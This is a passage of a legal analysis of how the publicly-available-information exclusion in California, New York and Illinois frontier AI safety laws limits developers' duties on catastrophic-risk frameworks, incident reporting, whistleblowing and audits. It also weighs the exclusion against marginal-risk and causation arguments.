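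The June text of New York's frontier AI law, which lacked the exclusion, may have been in force for eight days. Unless something else delayed it, it took effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after Hochul signed it. On March 27 she signed the amendment that postponed the act to 2027. The Attorney General would have had little reason to enforce the June text in between, because both chambers had already voted to replace it.

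New York's amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, replacing a test based on spending on computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also kept a provision from the June text that lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. After a weapon attack, a developer in New York can therefore argue both that the information was already public and that the attacker, or some other source, was to blame.

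### Illinois

Illinois adopted California's clause unchanged. The engrossed version of SB 315, the text passed by the chamber where the bill began, has the same three exclusions in the same order, according to the Illinois General Assembly. Legislators focused on other parts of the bill, including annual audits and a duty to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

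The Illinois bill has a single definition of catastrophic risk, limited to frontier models. It lacks the wider definition in California's Labor Code, so a warning about a frontier developer's smaller models would not concern a catastrophic risk under the bill, whether or not the information was public.

Because the clause is identical in all three states, a ruling in one could influence the others. New York and Illinois courts do not have to follow a California court's reading, but they would probably treat it as persuasive because their wording came from California. They would probably treat California's legislative history the same way, but the September 2025 legislative analyses do not explain why the clause requires a "substantially similar form."

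### What the exclusion removes from each duty

Large frontier developers must publish a framework covering ten topics, which are nearly the same in all three states. Four of them refer directly to catastrophic risk: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures to reduce the risk, the use of outside assessors, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The exclusion lets a developer leave risks from public information out of these four. The developer must still cover internal governance and the security of model weights.

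The exclusion probably removes little from a framework in practice, because thresholds concern what a model can do rather than particular pieces of information. A model that can repeat a specialist paper can usually also answer questions about it and adapt it to the user's situation. To use the exclusion when setting a threshold, a developer would have to separate the ability to repeat the paper from the other two, which is hard to do in a test.

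New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, which is slightly more demanding than California's requirement to describe how the developer "approaches" it. A New York regulator would therefore have a somewhat stronger basis for asking how a company decides what counts as public.

Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. Because of the exclusion, neither kind of summary has to cover risks from publicly available information.

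None of the three laws expressly requires a developer to disclose that it relied on the exclusion. If a published summary reports no significant weapon risk, readers cannot tell whether the model performed poorly in tests or performed well with answers that the company considered public. A developer that redacts part of a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years, but these requirements do not apply to a risk it leaves out under the exclusion.

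The exclusion removes some weapon attacks from the duty to report incidents. It also affects the reporting deadline, because a developer may need time to find out whether the information was public.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. A company could argue that it has not discovered one until it has checked whether the exclusion applies, which could take weeks if the information is specialised. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to wait for a search to establish whether the information was public. A developer in those states that has strong evidence its model helped with an attack, and no evidence yet that the information was public, should probably report first and amend the report later, as both laws allow.

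All three laws also require companies to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That duty applies only to critical safety incidents, so the exclusion can remove it too. However, a company that relied on the exclusion to stay silent in an emergency would be taking a large legal and moral risk.

California's whistleblower protection covers employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish such an employee for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A danger that comes only from public information is not a catastrophic risk, so the protection does not apply to reports about it.

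However, the employee does not have to be right. A report to the authorities requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that such a danger exists, and an anonymous report through the internal channel that large developers must provide requires only a good-faith belief. An engineer who reasonably thinks that a model's answers go beyond the published literature should therefore be protected, even if an expert later finds the same answers in an old journal. California's general whistleblower law also still applies.

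Contractors have less protection. They were covered until legislators made amendments after July, which the committee noted would remove protection for outside testers and auditors. These are often the people who compare a model's answers with what is already public.

New York's final act has no whistleblower protection, as MultiState points out. Illinois's bill provides for reports by covered employees and defines them the same way California does.

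In California and New York, the Attorney General can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, for four kinds of failure: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited statement about risk, not reporting an incident, and not following their own framework. The exclusion affects these penalties only indirectly, by reducing what the documents, statements and reports have to cover. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must also report incidents, but these provisions set no civil penalty if it fails to.

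The exclusion cannot affect one set of duties in New York. Large developers must file a statement about their ownership and contacts with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs. A company that fails to file can be charged $1,000 a day, regardless of what its models can do.

Only Illinois requires audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

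The auditor could be the first outsider to see how a developer decides that information is public. If the developer promises in its framework to search the scientific literature before excluding a risk, the auditor can check whether anyone did the search. The audit would be less useful if the framework does not mention the exclusion, because the auditor checks compliance with the law, which allows the developer to leave such risks out. An auditor who disagreed with the developer's reading of "substantially similar form" would have to decide, without official guidance on the phrase, whether the difference was a material deviation.

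### Who can apply or change the clause

California's version of the clause has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's takes effect a year later, and Illinois's framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028, so there has been little opportunity to apply the clause outside California.

Even in California, the public might not find out if a company relied on the exclusion. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. If a company did not report an incident because it considered the information public, the incident would be missing from the annual report unless someone else reported it.

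California's agencies also have little power to clarify the clause. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations that accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's, but SB 53 gives it no general power to interpret the definitions. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. That requirement doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the exclusion could stay the same while the thresholds in the other definitions change.

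The new office in New York has broader powers. It can adopt regulations to implement the act and can consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could probably define "substantially similar form" or require developers to disclose when they rely on the exclusion, but it could not repeal the clause. Its annual reports, which start in 2028, must include any changes it recommends to the act. The Illinois agency must do the same from 2029.

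A federal standard could also change which incidents developers must report, without any amendment to the state laws. All three laws let state officials accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. In California and New York, a developer that chooses to follow the federal standard violates state law if it fails to meet that standard. If the federal standard had no public-information exclusion, such a developer would have to report incidents that the state definition leaves out.

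Courts are most likely to interpret the clause in a case brought by a state Attorney General. New York's act creates no private right to sue, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties. California's SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the Legislature stated its intent "to create more transparency". California's Attorney General could cite both to argue for a narrow reading of the exclusion. A developer would probably reply that legislators added the exclusion to limit the law's reach, as the committee's list of concessions to opponents shows.

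The clause could also come before a California court if a company dismissed an employee who had warned the authorities about a model, and the employee sued for retaliation. The company might respond that the information was public and that there was no catastrophic risk to report. The court would have to decide whether the employee had reasonable cause to think the information was not public, but it might not have to decide whether it was. Reasonable cause would be easier for the employee to prove.

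The exclusion may also leave California's cities some room to regulate. SB 53 overrides local laws adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If a danger from public information is not a catastrophic risk, a city could argue that SB 53 does not stop it from regulating that danger. A developer would answer that the Legislature meant to settle the whole subject statewide, and a court might well agree.

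## What the words compare and what they leave open

With so little official guidance, a lawyer who wants to use the exclusion has to work from its words. Whether information was already public depends on five things: who would be looking for it, how hard they would look, what form it must be in, which sources count, and what date matters. Each version of the clause specifies some of these and leaves the rest to whoever applies it.

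### Five choices

Only the final text of SB 1047 identified who would be looking for the information, namely "an ordinary person". The June 5 version, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), did not specify for whom a harm had to be more difficult to cause. The June 20 version and SB 53 use only the word "publicly", which suggests any member of the public, including people with relevant expertise, such as retired chemists.

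None of the texts defines public availability by what the actual attacker could have found. Suppose a model gives a trained biologist an answer that he could have found within an hour using his university library card, but that an ordinary person could not have found. The exclusion in the final SB 1047 would not apply, because its test is what an ordinary person could find. The biologist's own abilities would matter only to whether the model had materially enabled the harm.

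Almost every version treated the effort of finding information differently. Under the June 5 text, a harm counted only if it would be "significantly more difficult" without the models. The June 20 text had no effort test, the final text restored one with the word "reasonably", and SB 53 dropped it again. Suppose the only copy of a report is in a public archive abroad, which admits anyone who books a month ahead. The report is public under the June 20 text. Under the final text it almost certainly is not, because few ordinary people would call that trip reasonable. Under SB 53 it is public again, unless a court decides that "accessible" by itself implies some practical ease.

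Only SB 53 addresses the form of the information, through the phrase "in a substantially similar form". The June 20 and final texts of SB 1047 refer just to "the information", which could mean the bare facts or the facts as the model presented them. The June 5 test did not need to mention form, because a more convenient form counted to the extent that it made the harm easier to cause.

The texts are clearer about which sources they rule out. The June 5 version ruled out covered models that had no exemption, the June 20 version ruled out no sources, the final SB 1047 ruled out all covered models and their derivatives, and SB 53 rules out foundation models.

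No version sets a date for the comparison with public sources. The June 5 text came closest, because a developer claiming an exemption had to judge its model before training it. But the developer could still have compared the model either with the sources available then or with those it expected to exist once people were using the model.

### Six cases

The table applies the four texts to six cases. Each case assumes that the model gave expert-quality help and that both the model and the resulting disaster would be large enough for the law to apply. "Counts" means that the law still covers the danger, and "outside" means that the wording excludes it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software or equipment.

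The June 20 column uses the wording proposed on June 18 in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), and the last column uses the enacted text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

| Case | SB 1047, June 5 | SB 1047, June 20 | SB 1047, final | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats a textbook passage | Outside, if the book makes the harm nearly as easy | Outside | Outside, if an ordinary person can reasonably get the book | Outside |
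| The model assembles a procedure from scattered specialist papers | Counts, if assembling it was much of the difficulty | Disputed | Probably counts | Probably counts, unless someone has published a similar assembly |
| A small open-weight model gives the same answer, and no other source has it | Probably outside | Outside | Probably outside | Counts |
| The only other source is a web page that a chatbot wrote | Probably outside | Outside | Disputed if a covered model wrote it, otherwise probably outside | Disputed |
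| The model works out why a user's own attempt failed | Counts, if the failure was a serious obstacle | Probably counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| An AI agent takes the harmful action itself | Counts only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without such models | Counts | Counts | Counts, if no human meaningfully oversees the agent |

When a model combines steps scattered across separate papers, a single review article that puts the same steps together can be enough for SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information to apply, even if only 200 people ever read the review. Without such a review, the exclusion probably doesn't apply, however easy the separate papers are to find.

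Help with a failed attempt resembles the advice about the gardener's own apple tree, and the developer would again reply that the model only applied a public rule to the user's facts. The strength of that reply depends on what the model added. Suppose a manual has a troubleshooting table with 40 symptoms and their causes, and the model tells the user that her problem is in row 17. That row is public in almost the same form, and the model's contribution was to match her muddled description to it. The developer has a decent argument if the match was easy, but if it took an expert's judgement, the answer contains something that the table does not.

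A developer would have a weak argument that the exclusion covers an agent's actions, such as a theft. An agent acts by producing output, and SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that generates "outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments", which would include the commands an agent sends to a computer. The developer could describe those commands as information that anyone can find in a software manual. But the exclusion covers a risk "from" information, and the danger of a command comes from a machine executing it.

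The developer has a better argument when someone supervises the agent. SB 53 covers an agent's cyberattacks and crimes only when no human meaningfully oversees them. If a person directs an agent that is helping to make a CBRN weapon, the law covers the danger only as expert-level assistance, and the exclusion for publicly available information can apply. The developer could argue that the agent merely followed a published procedure. A regulator would answer that carrying out a procedure is a different kind of help from supplying one, and does not consist of information.

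### Answers that a smaller model also gives

The final SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most clearly on small open-weight models. SB 1047 ruled out only covered models and their derivatives as sources of publicly available information, while SB 53 rules out every foundation model, whatever its size or cost. For the period before 2027, SB 1047 defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

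In 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models then available had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed for SB 1047 to cover them. On that estimate, every chatbot then on the market could have counted as a public source under the bill's final wording.

The baseline would also have risen as computing got cheaper. Suppose one company trains model A with slightly more than 10^26 operations for $120 million, and two years later another company trains model B with the same amount for $60 million. Only A is covered, although B may be just as capable. If B gives the public the same dangerous answer as A, A's developer can cite B as a source "other than a covered model". Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, so it could not have closed this gap.

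Small models could even have brought Calvin's example of a critical harm, the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers, within the exclusion. An ordinary person may be unable to combine such papers, but once an uncovered model could explain the jargon and combine them for her, the synthesis would arguably have been reasonably accessible to her from a permitted source. The exclusion would then have applied to everything except what only the largest models could do. Some people would consider that right, since in the excluded cases the largest models would add little to what smaller ones could already provide.

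The definition of a derivative had another gap, probably by accident. In the final text printed by the California Legislature, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If someone downloaded an open-weight covered model and fine-tuned it for $50,000, the result would not literally have been a derivative, and a developer could have argued that it was a permitted source. A court would probably have answered that the copy was still a covered model because it had gone through the original training, but the drafters had not made that clear.

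SB 53 avoids all of this because its baseline does not depend on size or price. The Legislature also found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. If small models may be dangerous, it makes sense not to treat their answers as harmless public knowledge. The drawback is that SB 53 can count a risk that would be almost the same without the developer's model, because users could switch to a free one.

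A developer might still rely on small models under another part of the definition, which requires that its own activities "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. It could argue that its contribution was not material if a free model would have given the attacker the same answer. Accepting this argument would let the developer use a general phrase to get what the exclusion specifically denies it, and courts usually let the specific provision control. But the developer can fairly reply that the exclusion decides only which sources make information public, and that causation is a separate requirement.

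The baseline still includes some AI systems, because not every AI system is a "foundation model". A specialised program trained on one kind of scientific data for one kind of task is not a foundation model, so its published results could count as a public source. The links a search engine returns lead to ordinary sources, but the summary above them is often written by a foundation model, in which case it would not count.

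### Web pages that chatbots wrote

The harder case is a chatbot's answer that someone has posted on a website. The Assembly committee conceded in 2024 that its exclusion did not address online information that had come from another advanced AI. Both later wordings exclude models as sources, but neither specifies how to treat a model's answer once it has been posted.

On a literal reading, the developer wins, because a website is a source other than a foundation model. The Legislature had the committee's warning from the year before and could have excluded information "generated by" a foundation model, but it excluded a type of source instead. The literal reading is also the only one a developer can apply by looking at a page, since a page rarely shows who or what wrote it.

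The regulator answers that the literal reading leaves the restriction on sources with almost no effect. Once a user had posted a model's answer on a forum, the developer could treat every later copy of it as public. The developer could even be the one to publish it. Legislators who ruled out foundation models as a source are unlikely to have wanted a single forum post to make a model's answer count as public.

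A workable reading lies between these. A page could count if the information on it originated somewhere other than a foundation model, regardless of who typed the words. If a chatbot wrote a web page that restates a chapter of a textbook, the exclusion would apply because the information came from the textbook. If a chatbot worked out something new and the page only displays it, the page would not count because it is a copy of the model's output. Pages whose human authors used a chatbot for research would fall in the middle, and a court would have to ask what the author had added.

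A practical difficulty with this reading is that the origins of information are hard to trace. A book printed in 1995 cannot contain information from a chatbot, so older material is the safest evidence for a developer. For anything recent, the result may depend on who has to prove where the information came from. As models write more of the web's text, developers will be able to safely cite a smaller share of recent material.

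SB 1047's final wording raised the same problem only for pages written by covered models, because a smaller model could itself be a source. Under the June 5 text, a page probably counted in the baseline even if a covered model wrote it, because the hypothetical person in the test lacked "access" to the models but could still read what they had written.

### Paywalls, archives, translations and leaks

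Much specialist knowledge is neither plainly public nor plainly secret. Courts in other areas of law have had to decide when such material counts as public, but SB 53 refers to none of their tests.

A journal article that costs $40 is probably "publicly accessible" under SB 53, because anyone with $40 can read it. It probably also counts as reasonably accessible to an ordinary person under SB 1047. An industry report that costs $5,000 is also open to anyone who pays, but it is not reasonably accessible to an ordinary person, so the two laws probably treat expensive material differently. If the publisher sells only to universities or to customers it has checked, the material is hard to call public under either law.

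Web archives raise a similar question about effort. When a website deletes a page, a copy often survives in an archive, where a person can find it only by knowing the old address. Because SB 53 says "accessible" without qualification, such a copy may count. A regulator could argue that a page nobody would come across is accessible only in theory, but that argument would be much easier to make if the statute still contained "reasonably".

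Foreign-language material makes it unclear who the searcher is, what counts as a similar form and what counts as the source. A paper in Finnish is accessible to the Finnish public. If a model gives an English-speaking user an English version, it presents the same facts in the same order but in entirely different words. SB 53 does not specify which public counts or whether a translation is a similar form. A developer could also argue that the user might have translated the paper herself. If she would have used a chatbot to do so, the paper would still be the source and the chatbot only a tool, so the ban on foundation models as sources would not obviously apply. But it would be odd if a developer could rely on a foundation model's translation to show that the public could get the information without a foundation model.

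The most serious of these gaps concerns material posted illegally. A thief might post a confidential report online, and thousands of people might download it. The clause does not require a lawful source, so a developer could argue that the exclusion covers anything the public can get, however it became available. A regulator would reply that the Legislature cannot have wanted one leak to free every developer from reporting the same material. The developer's reading is closer to the text, but it would be much less convincing if the company's own employee had posted the report, or if the site had taken the report down after an hour.

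### Form, facts and whole answers

"Substantially similar form" could refer to wording, detail or organisation. For example, a chatbot might condense a 300-page manual on pruning old apple trees into a list of twelve steps.

If form means wording, the list is different, because hardly a sentence matches. A wording test would make the exclusion very narrow and fairly pointless, since a developer could satisfy it by having the model quote the manual, which would be no safer. A lawyer might borrow a test from copyright law, which also uses "substantially similar" to decide whether one work has copied another's expression. But copyright doesn't protect facts, and an exclusion about weapons has to be mainly about facts.

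If form means detail, the test is whether the manual is as specific as the list. It probably is, since the list is a summary. A model that turned a general remark into exact quantities would fail this test, even if it kept the original order and most of the original words.

If form means organisation, the list may differ from the manual, because the twelve steps were scattered over 300 pages and someone had to pick them out and put them in order. This reading fits the danger best where the hard part is knowing which facts matter. It also best protects the law's coverage of synthesis, so regulators would prefer it. Developers would answer that any summary is organised differently from the original, so the exclusion would cover nothing a model is likely to write. A sensible court would probably consider detail and organisation together and ask whether a reader with only the public version would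 still have much of the work to do.

A court would also have to decide whether to compare the whole answer or each separate fact with public sources. Suppose an answer contains 20 statements, and 19 are public. If the court compares them one by one, it sets aside the 19 and asks whether the remaining statement adds a material risk. If that statement is a minor detail, the law does not cover the danger. If the court compares the whole answer, no public source matches it closely, and all 20 statements count.

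Whether the law compares each statement or the whole answer matters most when all 20 statements are public, each in a different paper. The exclusion then covers every statement taken one by one, but not the answer as a whole, which has never been published. In this scattered-papers case, SB 53's wording slightly favours the regulator. It requires the information to be accessible from "a source", where SB 1047 had "sources", which suggests that one source must contain the whole answer. This is a weak argument alone, because under a general rule in California's codes the singular includes the plural. The requirement of a similar form is a stronger argument, because 20 separate papers together do not have the form of one answer.

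The developer's best argument for comparing single facts is that whole answers are almost never identical to public sources. If one new sentence in a long answer defeated the exclusion, a developer could never rely on it. This is a fair objection to a strict whole-answer test, though the word "substantially" already allows for small differences.

### The date and the burden of proof

Suppose a company releases a model in March. In June the model gives a user an answer that nobody has published. A journal publishes the same material in September, and in December the user carries out an attack. The information was public when the harm occurred, but not when the company released the model or when the model gave the answer.

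Information can also become less available after a model's release. If a journal withdraws a paper in April, after a company has trained a model on it and released the model, then by June the model may be one of the few places where a user can still get information that was public at release.

Judging public accessibility as of the date of output fits the statute best. SB 53 uses the present tense, excluding information a model "outputs" if it "is" accessible, but California's general rules of interpretation weaken this argument because they let the present tense include the future. A better argument comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which includes harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A risk has to exist before it can materialise. If the model's answer created a catastrophic risk in June, an article publishing the same information in September does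 not change that.

Developers have a reasonable case for judging public availability at the date of release. They can check the literature for a whole model only then, not each time it answers a question, and the definition covers only "foreseeable" risks. A compromise based on the duties would use the release date for the published risk assessment and the date of the output for an incident report. Large developers also have to review their frameworks at least once a year, and could check then whether anything they had treated as public is no longer available.

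Both dates matter less than the burden of proof, at least in court. SB 53 assigns that burden in whistleblower cases. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. SB 53 has no comparable rule for the exclusion.

A developer would argue that the exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so an Attorney General who accuses it of failing to report an incident has to prove that there was one, and therefore that the information was not public. The developer would also argue that the drafters put a burden on developers elsewhere but did not do so here.

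The Attorney General answers that a negative of this kind is hard to prove. To show that information is not public in any similar form, the state would have to rule out every library, archive and website, whereas the developer needs to find only one document. The developer also has the records of what its model said, and it may know which documents it used in training. Courts often consider which side can more easily get the evidence, and whoever relies on an exception usually has to prove it. Together, these points make the regulator's position the stronger one. A middle course would require the developer to name a source and the state then to show that the source is inadequate.

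### Expert-level help and public facts

SB 53 counts a weapon risk only if the model gives "expert-level assistance", and it excludes information that is already public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed both provisions in its analysis without explaining how they fit together. They are hard to reconcile because most of what experts know is published.

If a court read the exclusion broadly, the weapons provision would cover only original discoveries, because a developer could trace nearly every sentence of a model's other answers to some paper or textbook. But an expert's help consists largely of published facts that she has learned, chosen and explained. A legislature worried only about discoveries would not have written "expert-level", since most experts never discover anything about weapons.

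If a court reads "expert-level" as meaning help that goes beyond public sources, the exclusion has no effect, because public information could never count as expert-level. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant, so neither extreme reading is attractive.

The strongest argument for regulators is that the definition covers "assistance" but excludes only "information". Assistance includes judging what a user needs, choosing among published methods, correcting mistakes and answering the next question. A model might do this over 60 messages, 50 of which repeat published material. The risk would come mainly from the guidance that connects the messages, which is not published anywhere. Two provisions support this reading: the clause requiring courts to interpret SB 53 liberally, and the exclusion's narrow requirement that the published information be in a similar form.

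Developers' strongest argument is that a chatbot can only give information. It chooses a method by telling the user which one to use, and corrects a mistake by telling her what went wrong. If "assistance" always went beyond "information", the exclusion would never apply to chatbots' help with weapons. It would then have almost no use, because the other dangers on the list concern what a model does by itself. A regulator therefore has to concede that some expert-level assistance falls within the exclusion.

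The two arguments can both be right if the exclusion covers documents that a model restates but not what the model adds by selecting, combining or adapting them. Neither provision is then redundant, because "expert-level" removes elementary facts and the exclusion removes expert material that someone has already published in much the same form. The law still covers personal guidance and the synthesis of sources, which is what SB 1047's sponsors wanted the ordinary-person wording to achieve.

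This reading would still benefit developers substantially. If the only published account of a method is in an obscure report, a model can quickly find it, restate it in plain English and remain within the exclusion, even if no ordinary person would have found the report. A regulator could object that finding and explaining the report counted as expert help. But the Legislature left out wording that had dealt with that situation a year earlier. The omission is limited evidence, since SB 53 was a new bill and the governor had vetoed the old one, but it is still the best available evidence that an obscure source can be enough under SB 53.

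## Arguments for and against counting only what the model adds

If an obscure report can be enough to trigger SB 53's exclusion, a developer may have no obligations over an answer that hardly anyone would have found without its model. Supporters of the exclusion accept that result, or something close to it, because they think the law should count only the danger a model adds. Critics reply that a model can add a great deal of danger by finding and explaining information that was already public.

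### The case for the exclusion

The simplest argument for counting only what the model adds is fairness. A bookshop that sells a chemistry textbook does not file a report with the state if a customer misuses it, and neither does a search engine that links to the publisher. If the law counted the same material only when it came from a chatbot, a developer's duties would depend on which product passed on the information rather than on how dangerous it was.

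The fairness argument for counting only what a model adds matters most to developers who publish their models' weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for dangerous questions and cut off a user who asks them. Once the weights are public, the developer can do neither and cannot take the weights back, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues explained in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Users can also train away a model's refusals, so the developer cannot promise that nobody will get a textbook passage out of the model. If that passage counted as a weapon risk, publishing almost any capable model would look dangerous, even though anyone could read the passage in the textbook.

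The US government took up this argument in 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported on powerful models with public weights, as a 2023 executive order required. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, from search engines and other existing technology, and from models whose weights were already public. It reasoned that open models should not face stricter rules than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks.

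Most of those who sent comments to the agency agreed with the approach, including Meta and Microsoft as well as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies biological threats. The code-hosting company GitHub came closest to the idea behind the exclusion, asking the agency to consider what dangerous information people could already find in books and internet searches. NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the publication of weights, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

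Supporters also argue that counting only what a model adds gives safety work a clear target. Any model trained on broad data can repeat a good deal of published science. If that counted, every frontier model would be considered a weapons risk, and a published assessment would not help readers distinguish a model that recites textbooks from one that can help a beginner recover from a mistake. The California working group's advice to focus on marginal risk is consistent with this argument.

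### What a full comparison involves

Kapoor and colleagues set out a method for measuring marginal risk. An analyst first identifies a threat and the people likely to carry it out, then estimates the existing risk without open models and how well society already defends against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could improve, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

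In one example, a model that gives out biological information from Wikipedia only duplicates an existing risk. Similarly, filters that catch fraudulent emails work whether a person or a model wrote the email, so an existing defence may also work against a new source of the same danger.

The method also explains why people disagreed so sharply about weapons. Some researchers showed that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, and others answered that the same information was on the internet. Both claims can be true, because an accurate answer is evidence of added risk only when compared with what a search would have found. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six left out part of this comparison. They concluded that these six studies alone could not show that open models had increased the risk, but not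 that the studies were wrong.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses the risk that open models add to existing technology, and reaches opposite results for two dangers. It judges that they add little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders can use the models too. It finds considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people. Image-editing software had made such fakes possible for years, but the models let people without editing skills make them easily, and of a particular person.

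The second result is a problem for anyone who cites the framework in support of the exclusion. The analysts found added risk because the models made it easy to produce images that people could already make. If they had asked only whether people could already make such images, they would have found no added risk. SB 53's exclusion mostly leaves out ease, since it depends on whether the information was accessible and not on how hard it was to find or use. Someone can therefore accept marginal risk as the right measure and still think the exclusion measures it badly.

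The framework's designers acknowledged that it also cannot weigh a model's benefits against its risks and does not cover dangers that nobody has yet thought of.

### Available information and information people use

The strongest objection to the exclusion is that it treats information people could have found as if they had found it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want to do something dangerous and one public web page explains how. A chatbot gives each of them a close paraphrase of the page. Without the chatbot, 90 would have found the page if they had all searched hard, but only 20 would have searched at all.

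Suppose a chatbot gives 100 people an answer that is on a public web page. Of these people, 90 could have found the page themselves, but only 20 would have. The chatbot therefore gave new information to 10 people if the measure is what they could have found, or to 80 if it is what they would have found. SB 53's exclusion covers the answer in all 100 cases, including the 10 in which the user could not have found the page. SB 1047's final text would probably have had the same effect, if a page that 90 people in 100 can find is reasonably accessible to an ordinary person.

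The number that matters for public safety is closer to 80, since a page that a would-be attacker never reads does not help him. Supporters can reply that the 80 did not want the information badly enough to search for it, so few of them would have done anything difficult with it. That is plausible for people who were idly curious, but less convincing for someone who searched a little and gave up after three pages of jargon, because the chatbot removes that obstacle.

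In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI examined a similar argument, that a developer adds little risk by weakening its safeguards when a rival's equally capable model already lacks them. For misuse, they wrote, total risk stays the same only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They considered the first two assumptions questionable and the last unlikely.

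The same conditions can be applied to a public web page as well as to a rival's model. A specialist paper meets them less well than a rival's chatbot does. Few people know that a given paper exists, switching to it may require knowing a foreign language or having a degree, and a chatbot and the paper together are more useful than either alone. The conditions mostly hold for a page that comes up first in a search, so excluding it does little harm.

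Critics often compare the model to a tutor. Published facts can be harmless to a beginner who does not understand them, and become dangerous once a patient tutor explains them. On the best reading of SB 53, the law still covers a model that corrects mistakes or combines papers, so the critics' worry is about a model that only finds the right report and restates it in plain English.

Supporters of the exclusion reply that a lack of information may not be what stops people from building weapons. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for a biological attack. They added that society may have better chances to intervene at later stages. Both studies tested early models, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The reply also supports the exclusion only in part.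 If the later stages are the hard part, repeating public information is a minor danger, but helping a user through those stages is a serious one, and developers should not be able to use the exclusion to leave that help out of their assessments.

### But-for causation

SB 1047 covered a harm only if a model had caused or "materially enabled" it, and SB 53 covers a risk only if a model will "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage. A model that merely repeated what an attacker already knew would probably not meet either test, so a separate exclusion for public information might be redundant.

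Whether SB 1047 counted only what a model added depends on what "materially" means in the bill. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often apply the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened anyway. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, took "materially" to mean that a model's contribution had to be "robust and counterfactually important to the outcome". Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to choose a reading.

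On this strict reading, the causation requirement and the exclusion give the following results:

| | The information was already public | The information was not public |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker would have succeeded without the model | Outside the law on both grounds | Outside the law, because the model was not a but-for cause |
| The attacker would have failed without the model | Outside the law, but only because of the exclusion | The harm counts |

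The exclusion changes the result only in the bottom left cell, where the method was public but the attack would have failed without the model. An example is an attacker who got his method from a chatbot and would never have looked for it in a library. The model is a but-for cause of the harm, yet the harm does not count because the library had a copy of the method. On the strict reading, then, the exclusion adds to the causation requirement, but the addition benefits only developers whose models gave decisive help.

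The exclusion is easier to defend if "materially" only means more than trivially. Suppose an attacker would have found a page within a week but got the same text from a chatbot in a minute. The chatbot was not a but-for cause, but a court might think that saving a week was more than trivial. The harm might then meet the causation requirement, and the exclusion would take it outside the law. Most people would accept that result, since the attack would have happened anyway. The drafters could not be sure that courts would choose the strict reading, so they had a sensible reason to add the exclusion.

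Supporters can also defend the bottom left cell on the ground that public availability is easier to verify than what an attacker would have done without the model. If an attacker dies and leaves only a chat history, nobody can establish whether he would have looked for the information in a library, but anyone can check whether the library had it. The difficulty is greater before a model's release, when the developer can still check public documents but would have to forecast the behavior of attackers it knows nothing about.

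Supporters of counting only what the model adds can also argue that a book may be a but-for cause of an attack. If a librarian helped an attacker find the method in a library, the attack might have been impossible without that help, but few people would want to hold the librarian responsible. The comparison has some force, although the case for responsibility would be stronger if the librarian had spent a month answering the attacker's questions about the method.

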